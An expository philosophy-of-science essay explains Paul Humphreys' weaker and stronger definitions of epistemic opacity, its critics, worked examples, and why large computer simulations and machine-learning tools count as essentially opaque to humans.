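# Paul Humphreys' definitions of epistemic opacity and essential epistemic opacity

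## The problem Humphreys was addressing

Epistemic opacity is a term from the philosophy of science ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge"). A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on its result. In the stronger case, essential epistemic opacity, that person could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are.

Both notions come from Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a British philosopher who earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1976 and taught at the University of Virginia from 1978 until the end of his career. He wrote on probability, explanation and emergence, and was one of the first philosophers to study scientific computing as a subject in its own right. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* counts him among the "unsung heroes" of the turn towards simulation in the philosophy of science.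 Others had remarked on the opacity of simulations in the late 1990s, but according to *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021), philosophers of science took up the question because of Humphreys.

### Models, simulations and core simulations

Weather forecasting is a good example of the kind of process Humphreys had in mind. Physicists have equations that relate the pressure, temperature and movement of air to how each changes. Those equations, together with the simplifications that make them usable, are a model of the atmosphere. For some models, a mathematician can solve the equations on paper and get a formula that gives the state of the system at any future time. Such a formula is called an analytic solution, and nobody has one for the weather.

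So forecasters calculate tomorrow's weather in small steps. They divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells, enter today's measurements, and have a computer work out the state of every cell a few minutes later. The computer then repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches tomorrow. A run of this kind is a computer simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) cautions that once modellers have cut continuous equations into steps, they are, strictly speaking, no longer solving the original equations. They get approximate values and hope that these are accurate enough.

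In 1990 Humphreys defined a computer simulation as any method, carried out on a computer, for exploring mathematical models where analytic methods are not available. This was too narrow, because scientists also simulate systems whose equations they could solve by hand. His 2004 book gives a more careful account, based on what he called a core simulation. A system provides a core simulation of an object or process when it is a concrete computing device that, by a process taking place in time, provides solutions to a model that correctly represents that object or process. In the forecasting case, the core simulation is the machine's long calculation, cell by cell. Turning the numbers into a moving map of rain is a separate step, and a full simulation includes both. In Humphreys' own example, a computer calculates a planet's position and velocity at successive moments, and a display then shows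 a dot travelling round an ellipse.

The words "concrete" and "in time" matter for what follows. In a later article, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called it a category mistake to say that a file of code is a simulation. The code becomes one only while it is running. Running takes time, which a logician may ignore but which matters to a forecaster, because even a good weather model is useless for prediction if it produces its results after the weather has occurred.

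### The account of 2004

Humphreys discusses opacity on pages 147 to 151 of *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He writes that in many simulations, the link between a core simulation's initial and final states is epistemically opaque because most of the steps between them are "not open to direct inspection and verification".

Suppose a modest simulation has a grid of 100,000 cells with five quantities in each, and the computer updates every quantity 1,000 times. That makes 500 million updates. A person who checked one every second, without sleeping, would need almost sixteen years. Beisbart gives the example of HadCM3, a climate model that the British Met Office runs. A run might end in the number 0.44, meaning that in the model the sea rises by 0.44 metres on average. The scientists have the starting values and the result, but they have not followed the steps between them.

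Most later writers take from Humphreys' *Extending Ourselves* the idea that opacity comes from the number of steps in a process. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), for instance, attributes it to there being more relevant steps than a human can follow. But Thagard, in a review of Humphreys' book, found two sources of opacity in it: a process may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking the inputs to the outputs. Slowing the machine down would help with the first, at least in principle, but not the second.

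Humphreys drew two consequences, one of which is that opacity can reduce understanding. Someone who derives a result on paper can find the line where a surprising term came in, but someone who has run a simulation usually cannot. However, as Beisbart notes, Humphreys also held that leaving out some of the details can increase understanding.

The other consequence is that scientists should stop insisting on transparency in computational science. This advice fits the plan of the book, which draws a parallel between computational methods and scientific instruments. Instruments have extended what humans can observe beyond the senses, and computers have extended the range of mathematics they can use. Astronomers keep using the telescope even though the naked eye cannot confirm what it shows. But if scientists are not to check the steps of a computation, they need some other reason to believe the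 result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, complain that Humphreys pointed to opacity as a new problem without suggesting any solution.

It is less clear than the literature suggests whether the book already had a general definition, one that covers any process and any knower. Durán and Formanek write that Humphreys proposed the definition in the book and repeated it in 2009, but the page they cite for its wording is in the 2009 article. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* credits both the weaker and the stronger definition to the two works together. Beisbart quotes the 2004 sentence as a remark about simulations and cites the 2009 article for the definition of opacity in processes generally.

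In a footnote to the article, Humphreys explains that the book used only the plain term "epistemically opaque", and that he had since come to think it useful to distinguish a weaker from a stronger sense. The distinction therefore dates from 2009, and San Pedro is wrong to attribute it to the book. The footnote leaves open whether the book defined the plain term in general. The sentence about core simulations is not a general definition, because it concerns most of the steps in many simulations and does not mention a knower. The 2009 article is the text to cite for both definitions.

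### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

That article was a reply to two other philosophers of science. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, had argued that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They had no quarrel with the science, and even endorsed Humphreys' view that computational methods are a significant and permanent addition to it. Their complaint was about philosophers, Humphreys among them, who thought that simulation called for a new philosophy of science. They found four claims in this literature:

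- Simulations create a kind of parallel world in which to experiment.
- They demand a new epistemology, that is, a new theory of knowledge.
- They demand a new account of how models relate to real things.
- Simulating is an activity of its own kind, somewhere between theorising and experimenting.

Frigg and Reiss responded to each claim by looking for the supposedly new feature in older science, and they mostly found it. For example, researchers who give mice cancer to learn about smoking in humans also study one system in place of another, and thought experiments share features with both theory and experiment.

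They divided the problem about knowledge into two questions. The first was whether the computed answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a matter for mathematicians. The second was whether the model represents its target correctly, which can be asked of any model, including those solved by hand. Neither question seemed to need a new theory of knowledge.

Frigg and Reiss did grant one difficulty. If a model with an analytic solution fails to fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, unless someone made a mistake in the algebra. If a simulation fails, the assumptions, the algorithm, or both may be wrong, and even if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out. Frigg and Reiss treated this as a case of the Duhem problem, which is that a test bears on several hypotheses at once and so cannot show which one is false. They conceded more than they suggested, because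 it follows that scientists can have a simulation that works without knowing why it works, which is very close to what Humphreys meant by opacity. Humphreys pointed out that they never discuss opacity.

The sharpest exchange was over a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. With the hinge locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation has an analytic solution, but with the hinge free, it can only be solved numerically. Frigg and Reiss observed that the symbols for angle, position and momentum stand for the same things in both cases. They said that if a mathematician invented a new class of functions and solved the hinged pendulum on paper, that would be an advance in mathematics, and nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

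Humphreys thought that an analytic solution would change the relation a great deal, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Frigg and Reiss seem to be right about what the equation means, and Humphreys gave no reason to think otherwise. But he was asking how people get from the equation to a prediction, and an analytic solution does change that. His answer, however, makes opacity depend on the mathematics people have, so a discovery could remove it from a given case. Humphreys accepted this consequence. He replied that computational methods are unavoidable in the present era, and that this is enough to make them interesting to philosophers, just as Ptolemy's apparatus for computing the planets' orbits still is.

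Eric Winsberg, another of the philosophers criticized, defended the novelty of simulation without appealing to opacity, on which Humphreys' case relies heavily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg argued that the mathematical question and the modelling question cannot be separated so neatly, because modellers sometimes choose their equations partly so that calculation errors will cancel.

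### The anthropocentric predicament

The reply about the pendulum drew on a much broader claim: Humphreys argued that computational science raises new issues because its methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Locke and Hume wrote about human understanding. In the twentieth century Quine and Kuhn still wrote about communities of human scientists, and Bas van Fraassen's empiricism rests on what human senses can detect. Humphreys thought this exclusive focus on humans no longer fits a growing number of fields, because there are now epistemic authorities superior to humans. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) explains this as meaning that computers can produce reliable results that no human or group of humans could produce by themselves.

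This leaves people with the problem of how to understand and evaluate computational methods that go beyond their own abilities, which Humphreys named the anthropocentric predicament. He distinguished it from the older problem of how to know the world from a merely human point of view. In the older problem, the theories and representations that stand between people and the world are at least suited to human minds, whereas in computational science people build them partly to suit the machine. For example, how someone writes an equation can determine whether a computer is able to solve it.

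Humphreys wrote only that the predicament and opacity are related, but later writers have made more specific claims. Durán and Formanek call opacity the most direct consequence of the predicament. They note that another critic, Julian Newman, instead treats opacity as a condition for the predicament.

He also distinguished two scenarios in which the predicament might be discussed. In the hybrid scenario, machines carry out at least part of the science and humans still have to deal with it. In the automated scenario, machines do all of it. Humphreys found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near future and confined his article to that. The choice affects what opacity is about, because a philosopher could leave human cognitive abilities out of an account of fully automated science but not of hybrid science, where someone has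 to read the output and decide whether to believe it.

Some calculations were too large for one person even before electronic computers existed. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Each human computer needed to understand only one step, but the mathematician in charge could in principle check every step, so the work as a whole was not opaque. Humphreys dated the break with this arrangement to the 1940s, when scientists first ran simulations on electronic machines and parts of the path from theory to application became inaccessible to humans.

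Humphreys thought the predicament raised four issues that philosophers of science now had to face. The first was opacity. The second was how a computational model makes contact with real systems, which he took to involve more than the meaning of its symbols. The third was the role of time, since a core simulation is an event with a duration. The fourth was the need to ask what scientists can do in practice, not only in principle. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a future computer that calculates every state of a system "in no time at all", and had said that nothing would be lost. Humphreys called this a philosophical fantasy and wrote that all four issues depend on the fact that a core simulation takes place in real time.

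Humphreys began with two definitions of opacity, one covering what an agent does not know and the other what an agent cannot know.

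## The two definitions, clause by clause

Both definitions are on page 618 of Humphreys' 2009 article. The weaker one is about what an agent, X, knows at a time, t. A process is epistemically opaque to X at that time if and only if at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is something that X "does not know". Under the stronger one, the process has essential epistemic opacity for X if and only if, "given the nature of X", it is impossible for X "to know all" of those elements.

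In the weaker definition, Humphreys wrote "just in case" where this paraphrase has "if and only if". Philosophers use the two phrases interchangeably, so his condition is both sufficient and necessary. San Pedro describes it as only sufficient, which would allow a process to be opaque to someone who knew everything relevant about it, a possibility that Humphreys' wording rules out.

To show the structure of the definitions, let R(P) be the set of relevant elements of a process P, and let K(X, e, t) mean that X knows element e at time t.

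P is opaque to X at t ⟺ ∃e ∈ R(P): ¬K(X, e, t)

P is essentially opaque to X ⟺ ¬◇ₓ ∃t ∀e ∈ R(P): K(X, e, t)

The first line means that P has at least one relevant element that X does not know at t. In the second line, ◇ₓ stands for "X's nature allows that", so the line means that X's nature does not allow X to know all the relevant elements at any time. The symbols do not specify how strict "does not allow" is, what counts as knowing an element, or which elements are relevant.

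### Not knowing and being unable to know

The weaker definition contains "does not know" rather than "cannot know", so a process is opaque in this sense to anyone who has never looked into it. Eric Winsberg and Ramón Alvarado, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation in February 2026, give bookbinding as an example. Most people do not know how it works, though they could find out in an afternoon.

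Later writers often restate epistemic opacity in terms closer to Humphreys' stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, than to the weaker one. Durán and Formanek's version, which Beisbart quotes, requires that X "can't survey" all the steps of a justification. San Pedro reproduces Humphreys' wording correctly but first introduces opacity as, roughly, the impossibility of checking every step. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls it an "inability" to survey the steps between a known input and a desirable output in time for whoever has to decide, which adds a deadline that is in neither of Humphreys' definitions.

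The slip is understandable, since plain ignorance seems too common to be interesting. Alvarado complains that calling a piece of technology opaque in the weaker sense gives no interesting information about it. Beisbart similarly argues that an agent may simply not know something, and that this counts as opacity only if there is a barrier to knowing it. But he doesn't want to define opacity as impossibility either, because then nobody could ever overcome it. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart has found a real gap, since Humphreys has no separate term for the many things that X doesn't know but could find out with enough effort.

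The weaker definition is also easy to satisfy because one unknown element is enough. The weather simulation described earlier would still be opaque to someone who had followed all but one of its 500 million updates.

Both definitions describe a process as opaque. San Pedro concludes that equations, algorithms and theorems are not opaque in themselves, and that only a process that uses them can be. This fits Humphreys' point that a file of code is not yet a simulation. A programmer may know every line of a forecasting program without knowing any of the values it computed last night. Humphreys did not always reserve the term for processes. In his reply about the hinged pendulum, he wrote of the opacity of the relation between a model and its application, and in a 2017 paper with Alvarado, which Beisbart discusses, he applied the notion to representations.

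Finally, only the weaker definition includes a time t. A process that is opaque to X today may become transparent once X learns more, and may become opaque again if X forgets. San Pedro explains the lack of a t in the stronger definition by assuming that an agent's nature does not change. Without that assumption, the stronger definition would need a t too, since a child, for example, grows into an adult who can follow much longer calculations.

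### A ten-step calculation

Take a calculation that starts from 3 and has ten steps, each of which doubles the number and subtracts 1. The results are 5, 9, 17, 33, 65, 129, 257, 513, 1,025 and 2,049. Suppose that all ten steps are relevant, and that knowing a step means knowing its result and knowing that the result is correct.

The process is opaque to a novice who sees only the 3 and the 2,049, but it would stop being opaque if the novice spent a few minutes working it out with a pencil. It is not opaque to an expert who has just worked through all ten steps, though it would be if the expert had skipped the eighth.

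An agent who can remember only three steps and has no paper forgets the first step on learning the fourth. The process is opaque to this agent at every moment, and no amount of effort will help. It is also permanently opaque to an agent who cannot grasp any number above 200, because that agent can never know the last four steps.

The two limited agents fail in different ways. For the one who cannot grasp large numbers, there are particular steps that can never be known:

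∃e ∈ R(P): ¬◇ₓ ∃t K(X, e, t)

The forgetful agent can know any one of the ten steps, but not all ten together. An agent who can never know one of the elements can't know the complete set either, but the reverse does not follow. Because Humphreys wrote "to know all", a process is essentially opaque to any agent who cannot know the complete set, so the calculation is essentially opaque to both agents.

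The stronger definition says that the agent cannot know all of the relevant elements. Winsberg and Alvarado paraphrase it without the word "all", as if the elements were individually unknowable to the agent. Humphreys encouraged both readings. Just after the definitions, he wrote that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation, which concerns the complete set. He then wrote that automation had made the details of parts of the process "completely inaccessible to humans", which concerns particular elements.

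For simulations, the complete set is what matters, since anyone with a calculator and the right numbers can redo a single update in a weather forecast. Beisbart therefore describes the problem Humphreys raised as "global opacity", a term from Imbert's *Computer simulations and computational models in science* (2017), meaning that the whole computation is opaque even though single computations may be transparent.

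The stronger definition has no t, but San Pedro reads it as requiring that the agent's nature prevent full knowledge of the process at any given time. Without that requirement, someone could object that the forgetful agent can know all ten steps, since by the end of the calculation it will have known each of them at some time. San Pedro's is the better reading, and the symbols above follow it, because otherwise a process could be opaque to an agent for a whole lifetime, purely because of the agent's memory, and still not be essentially opaque.

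### A stronger sense or a different kind?

Humphreys called his two notions the weaker and the stronger sense of opacity. He was right in the logical sense, where one claim is stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it. If X's nature rules out knowing all the elements of a process, then X never knows them all, so an essentially opaque process is also opaque to X at every moment. But a process can be opaque to someone at every moment without being essentially opaque, since a novice who never picks up the pencil never learns the ten steps but could have learned them. San Pedro accordingly treats essential opacity as just a special case of the weaker notion.

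In the Stanford entry, Winsberg and Alvarado write that essential opacity is "a different kind of opacity", not just a stronger version of epistemic opacity. They give two reasons and credit both to Alvarado. First, essential opacity arises from the agent's nature, not from circumstances or the particular time. Second, no agent of that nature can overcome the obstacle.

Neither reason affects the implication. Alvarado has noticed that the same ignorance can have different causes. A person in a dark room cannot tell a red thread from a green one, and neither can a colour-blind person in daylight, but a lamp would help only the first. Colour-blindness is a special case of being unable to tell the threads apart, and it is also a different kind of obstacle from darkness. The two views are compatible in the same way. San Pedro is right about which processes fall under which definition, and Alvarado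 is right that the difference matters in practice, because a scientist who merely does not know the steps can learn them, whereas one who could never know them all needs some other reason to trust the result.

Alvarado's point about other agents of the same nature depends on what a nature is. If X's nature is what it shares with every member of its kind, then whatever that nature makes impossible for one human is impossible for all. San Pedro allows two agents to differ in nature whenever their capacities differ, and on that view a long calculation could be essentially opaque to most people but not to a prodigy at mental arithmetic. Humphreys did not define "nature", but his conclusions are about what no human can do, so he seems to have meant something humans have in common.

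The word "essentially" can also mislead by suggesting that opacity is part of the essence of the process. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that the phrase "given the nature of X" rules this out. Essential opacity depends on the agent as well as the process, and it does not hold in every possible world. For example, the ten-step calculation is essentially opaque to the forgetful agent but clear to the expert.

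The phrase "given the nature of X" is also ambiguous. It may mean that X's nature stays fixed while we ask what X could know, or that X's nature is the reason X could not know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. Alvarado's claim that essential opacity arises from the agent's nature requires the second reading. The difference does not matter in the cases so far, but it does for a kind of opacity that does not come from agents.

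### Degrees of opacity

Both of Humphreys' definitions are binary. In the footnote about weaker and stronger senses, he remarked that one could also define partial and full opacity, but he left this to the reader. A natural way is to call a process partially opaque to X if X knows some but not all of its relevant elements, and fully opaque if X knows none. One could also measure the share of elements that X does not know. By that measure, a ten-step calculation is 60% opaque to a novice who has worked out four of the steps.

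San Pedro thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such differences, and supports the idea of degrees with three comparisons. A process can be more opaque to an agent now than later, more opaque to one agent than to another at the same time, or more opaque than another process to the same agent. On this view, essential opacity is the lowest degree of opacity a process can have for an agent, given the agent's nature. For the forgetful agent the limit is 70%, because seven of the ten steps will always be missing.

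The definitions are yes-or-no, since X either knows all the elements or does not. San Pedro therefore goes too far in adding that nothing in the definitions forces this view. A glass is likewise either full or not full, even though we can ask how far from full it is. The comparisons show that degrees are a useful addition to the definitions, but not that the definitions already contain them.

San Pedro's main example is a simple pendulum, which has no hinge in its arm. The equation for its motion contains the sine of the angle θ, and San Pedro treats it as a problem for a computer. (An exact solution exists, but it requires special functions called elliptic functions.) For small swings, a physicist can replace sin θ with θ itself. At 10 degrees the two differ by only about half a per cent. The simplified equation has a short solution:

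θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

Here θ₀ is the pendulum's release angle, L is the length of its arm and g is the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity, and can eliminate it if that knowledge leads to a problem with an analytic solution.

If opacity belongs to processes, as San Pedro holds, then the physicist has replaced the original computation with a different process that gives nearly the same answers for small swings, and the original is as opaque as before. San Pedro describes the change as turning one process into another, and considers that the opacity may have moved into the expert knowledge instead of disappearing.

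San Pedro also limits full transparency to processes that involve only equations with analytic solutions, which Humphreys' definitions do not do. The expert knows every step of the ten-step calculation without using a formula, and using the cosine formula is opaque to someone who has never learned trigonometry.

Beisbart's degrees measure how hard it is to know and understand something, not how much is missing. By this measure, a process is more opaque to a researcher missing a single step that would take a year to reconstruct than to a novice who has not yet started on the ten steps but could easily supply them all. Beisbart's measure is probably more useful for deciding what to do about an opaque process, but it is further from what Humphreys defined.

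### Opaque to whom?

Both definitions are relative to an agent, but Humphreys often didn't specify one. For example, he wrote that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading such remarks as referring to a human being, or a scientist, with average abilities. He argues that the vagueness of "average" doesn't matter because simulations are opaque wherever one sets the average.

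Taking the agent to be an average human works well for essential opacity, which depends on what an agent is able to know, but less well for the weaker notion, which depends on what the agent actually knows at a given time. Average abilities do not determine what anyone knows at noon today, so the question of whether the ten-step calculation is opaque, in the weaker sense, to the average human at that time has no answer. One would have to name a person or make a claim about everyone, such as that nobody knows all the steps at noon.

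Greif describes a similar division. For individuals, opacity varies with what they know and what they want from a model. At a general level, it depends on the amount, kind and complexity of information that an agent or a whole population can process. Humphreys considered both humans and other possible agents, whereas Beisbart considers only humans. Some writers on artificial intelligence are more specific still and discuss opacity to particular stakeholders with their own knowledge and aims.

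Humphreys did not say whether X could be a team. If ten people each carry out one step of the calculation, it is opaque to each of them, but it is unclear whether the team knows all ten steps. He had little need to decide, since he thought that no individual or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations.

A more basic objection is that some opacity does not depend on any agent's limitations. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) observes that the usual accounts attribute opacity to the agent's lack of technical skill, failure to follow good practice or, in Humphreys' case, nature. He argues that some cases, especially in simulation and machine learning, do not arise from such limitations or change with them, and that the limitations therefore cannot explain these cases. He calls them agent-neutral and agent-independent.

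A simulation could draw random numbers from electrical noise in a chip, use each number once, and leave no readable trace of it during the run or afterwards. If the numbers are relevant to the result, nobody could ever know all the relevant elements of that run, even with a better memory or a faster mind.

Humphreys could reply that his weaker definition covers this case. Whoever X is, there is something relevant that X does not know, so the process is opaque to every X. Including an agent in a definition does not imply that the agent is at fault, and a definition only has to pick out the right cases, not explain them. Doctors can define a fever by body temperature without saying what causes it. Alvarado's argument therefore fails as an objection to the weaker definition, but it does show that no one can learn from the definition where the opacity comes from or how to reduce it.

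The stronger definition has a more serious problem, because "given the nature of X" is ambiguous. If the phrase only means that X's nature stays fixed, the run with the lost numbers is essentially opaque to everyone. If it means that X's nature must be the reason X can't know all the elements, the run is not essentially opaque to anyone, even though nobody could ever know all its elements. Humphreys probably meant the second, since he traced the special features of simulations to the limits of human cognitive abilities. In that case, some opacity that nobody could ever remove falls only under his weaker definition, which also covers bookbinding.

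## Why computer simulations count as essentially opaque

Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. He gave his reasons in a few sentences after the definitions, and they amount to this argument:

1. The epistemically relevant elements of a simulation are its computational steps.
2. The steps are too many and too fast for any human or group of humans to examine and justify them all.
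3. This limit comes from human nature.
4. Therefore, simulations are essentially opaque to humans.

Beisbart points out that a large number of steps makes a process opaque only if all of them are relevant. Whether all the steps in a simulation are relevant is disputable, but we can suppose for now that they are.

The conclusion should be that most, not all, computer simulations are essentially opaque. In a footnote, Humphreys wrote only that "almost all contemporary simulations" are beyond the unaided human intellect, and he mentioned two agent-based models that people first ran by hand. He sometimes left out the qualification, and San Pedro takes him to mean that every computer simulation is necessarily opaque to humans.

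### Agent-based simulations

In an agent-based simulation, the programmer gives simple rules to many individual units instead of writing equations for the whole system, and the computer applies the rules repeatedly. The units are called "agents", though they are not knowers like X. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood, the two groups tend to end up in separate blocks. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

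Humphreys used agent-based simulations to illustrate opacity because their large-scale patterns often appear only when someone runs the simulation, and because scientists cannot follow the details between the model and its output. The rules do not mention patterns such as segregated blocks or gliders. He quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of computer tape it would produce.

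The hand-run versions show that a process can have one of these two features without the other. Someone who moves coins around a board according to Schelling's rules has examined every step, yet still has to play the game through to see the blocks form. Beisbart would call even simple cases like the Game of Life opaque, because it is hard to understand how their outcomes arise. Under Humphreys' definitions, a process that produces a surprising pattern is opaque only if people cannot know all of its steps, so the argument depends on the speed and number of those steps.

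### Counting the steps

As an illustration, suppose a simulation has a million cells and 10,000 time steps, and the computer performs 100 operations per cell at each step. That makes 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 10² = 10¹² operations. Suppose also that a person can check one operation per second and never sleeps. For comparison, the second row of the table covers one second of work by a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

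| Operations to check | One person | A million people | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 31,700 years | under 12 days | about 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ | 31.7 billion years | 31,700 years | about 4 years |

Speed is an obstacle mainly because it allows so many steps. The faster machine would finish the 10¹² operations in a millionth of a second, but if it stored each result, people could read them later at their own pace. At eight bytes a result, the record would take up eight terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. If the machine ran at full speed for a whole second, however, it would produce eight million terabytes of results.

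The table supports Humphreys' claim about individuals, since nobody lives for 31,700 years. His claim about groups is less secure. Hiring a million people for 12 days would be very expensive, but human nature doesn't rule it out, and de Prony's human computers divided their work in much the same way. The claim about groups does hold for the faster machine, because checking one day of its work would take everyone on Earth about 340,000 years.

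It is also unclear, as with any team, whether the million checkers would together know all the steps. Humphreys saw a parallel with large research teams, in which no one person understands all of the work, but he wrote that the sources of opacity in computational science are "very different". He probably meant that somebody has examined each part of a research team's work, whereas nobody has examined most of the steps in a computer's run. That difference would disappear once the million checkers had examined every step.

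Humphreys has to choose whether only individuals count as knowers or groups do too. If only individuals count, a simulation of 10¹² steps is essentially opaque to everyone. But so is any collaboration whose combined work no member could check in a lifetime, even if it uses no computers, so opacity would not be new. If groups also count, opacity on this scale is new, but it is essential only for simulations too large for any group to check.

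### What kind of impossibility?

The third premise depends on how one reads "impossible" in Humphreys' stronger definition. Durán and Formanek consider three standard readings of the word and reject them all:

- **Logical:** something is possible if it involves no contradiction. The idea of a human checking 10¹² steps is not contradictory, so this reading would make hardly any simulation essentially opaque.
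- **Metaphysical:** what is possible for X depends on X's essence. Philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle, and Durán and Formanek think that only a "dogmatic decree" could settle which processes are essentially opaque.
- **Physical:** something is possible if the laws of nature allow it. Durán and Formanek reply that one must then choose a theory, because Newton's physics and Einstein's allow different things.

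The worry about physics seems misplaced, because the number of calculations a person can check depends on their brain and lifespan, not on the choice between Newton's and Einstein's physics.

Durán and Formanek propose a common-sense reading instead, on which human possibilities are those open to people who act in finite time and space with finite mental capacities. This is closer to what Humphreys needs, but "finite" is too weak, because every completed simulation has a finite number of steps and 31,700 years is a finite time. The reading works only because Durán and Formanek add that the exact amount of finitude depends on the agent. For humans, a natural limit would be a lifetime.

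With a limit like that, even the logical reading works. A being who lives for at most 120 years and makes at most one check a second cannot, without contradiction, check 10¹² steps, because 120 years contain fewer than four billion seconds. The kind of impossibility therefore matters less than what belongs to human nature. Lifespan and memory are good candidates, but lack of money is not, which is why the million checkers are a problem for Humphreys.

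### In practice and in principle

Humphreys' claim was about what individuals and groups can do "in practice". In his article's section "In practice, not in principle", he criticised the philosopher Manfred Stöckler for writing that people could, in principle, work out everything in a simulation without computers. Durán and Formanek accordingly treat essential opacity as a matter of what is possible in practice.

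But essential opacity needs more than a practical obstacle, since many things are impossible in practice only because nobody will pay for them. Humphreys' 2009 article addresses this in a sentence that is cut short: just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, "neither can humans in principle". The 2011 version, which Durán and Formanek quote in a footnote, continues "be given the attributes of unbounded memory and arbitrarily fast computational speed". Humphreys accepted that philosophers may idealise the people they discuss, but argued that a being with unlimited memory and speed would no longer be human. The limits that make simulations opaque therefore also hold in principle, provided "in principle" refers to what is possible for humans.

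Still, checking 10¹² steps does not require unlimited powers. A person who could make 1,000 checks a second would finish in under 32 years. Humphreys must therefore also claim that humans could not be made to check even that fast. He is very likely right, but this claim depends on facts about human brains and does not follow from the general point about idealisation.

Humphreys also said, in his reply to Frigg and Reiss, that analytic solutions would make the opacity disappear. This is in tension with the idea that the opacity comes from human nature, because a discovery in mathematics would not change people's lifespans or memories.

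The best reply is that the solution on paper would be a different process from the original run, as with San Pedro's pendulum. The original run would be just as opaque, but scientists would no longer need it. This makes Humphreys consistent but limits what human nature can explain. It explains why a particular computation is opaque to people, but whether science has to rely on such computations depends partly on the mathematics available.

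### Can scientists reduce the opacity?

San Pedro argues that they can, and concludes from the small-swing solution for the simple pendulum that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque.

That conclusion is correct, but there is an easier way to reach it than the physicist's shortcut. Suppose the computer follows the pendulum for ten seconds in steps of a hundredth of a second, with 20 operations per step, for a total of 20,000 operations. Someone who spent a minute on each and worked eight hours a day could check them all in six weeks. The simulation is therefore opaque to anyone who hasn't done this, but not essentially opaque to humans.

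San Pedro anticipates the objection that a problem solved on paper is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that this depends on what the term covers. In a narrow sense, a simulation is only the numerical calculation. In a broad sense, it also includes choosing a model, simplifying it and displaying the results, so the small-swing calculation could count. San Pedro also considers the objection that no computer is involved, and replies that both methods end in a table of numbers and differ only in that one may take more steps, time or effort. But for Humphreys, the number of steps is what makes a process essentially opaque, so this reply concedes the difference that his argument relies on.

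In a larger case, a simplification that cut a simulation from 10¹² operations to a million would let one person check the new version in 12 days. Climate scientists make similar simplifications when they use a short formula for something too small or complicated to calculate directly. San Pedro suggests that the opacity may have moved into the expert knowledge. This is implausible for the pendulum, because a physicist can show on paper how small the error is. It is more plausible for a formula that a modeller has taken from someone else without knowing how they arrived at it.

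Newman (2015) makes a more radical objection in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*. He argues that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", and that when simulation software is opaque, the cause is poor engineering, not human nature. Other philosophers had observed that when a climate model fails to match the data, scientists often cannot find which part is at fault. Newman blames this on programmers who patch code together without dividing it into clean components. He cites a study of one large software system in which defects spanning several components took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component.

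Newman grants that nobody can check every path through a large program, but he thinks good design makes this unnecessary. Simple arithmetic supports him. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion. If its programmers divide it into four components with ten branches each, every component has 1,024 paths, so 4,096 tests cover every path within the components. This works only if the components do not affect one another in unexpected ways, which is why Newman cares so much about clean design.

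Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates opacity. They draw on Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute's account of information hiding, which means designing software so that programmers can work on one part without seeing the details of another. For example, someone who calls a ready-made function to multiply two tables of numbers does not see how the machine moves those numbers through memory. Durán and Formanek infer that some opacity is unavoidable even in well-made software.

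Appealing to information hiding doesn't fully answer Newman. A programmer who hides a detail usually leaves it where someone else can look it up, so information hiding by itself produces only the weaker kind of opacity. A better answer is that Newman is discussing the program, whereas Humphreys was discussing the run. If a run performs 10¹² operations, no individual can check them all, however well the program is organised. Newman mainly disagrees with the premise that every one of those steps is relevant. If scientists can justify a result by testing the program's components, they may not need to know the individual steps.

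### Machine learning and language models

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, extends Humphreys' argument to machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for the task. Many such tools, including the image classifiers that scientists use to sort pictures, run computations too fast and complex for any human to grasp. Koskinen's concern is that this conflicts with a widely held view of trust in science. Scientists often use instruments they do not understand, which the view accepts because somebody else understands the instruments and can take responsibility for them. Nobody can do this for a tool that is essentially opaque to humans.

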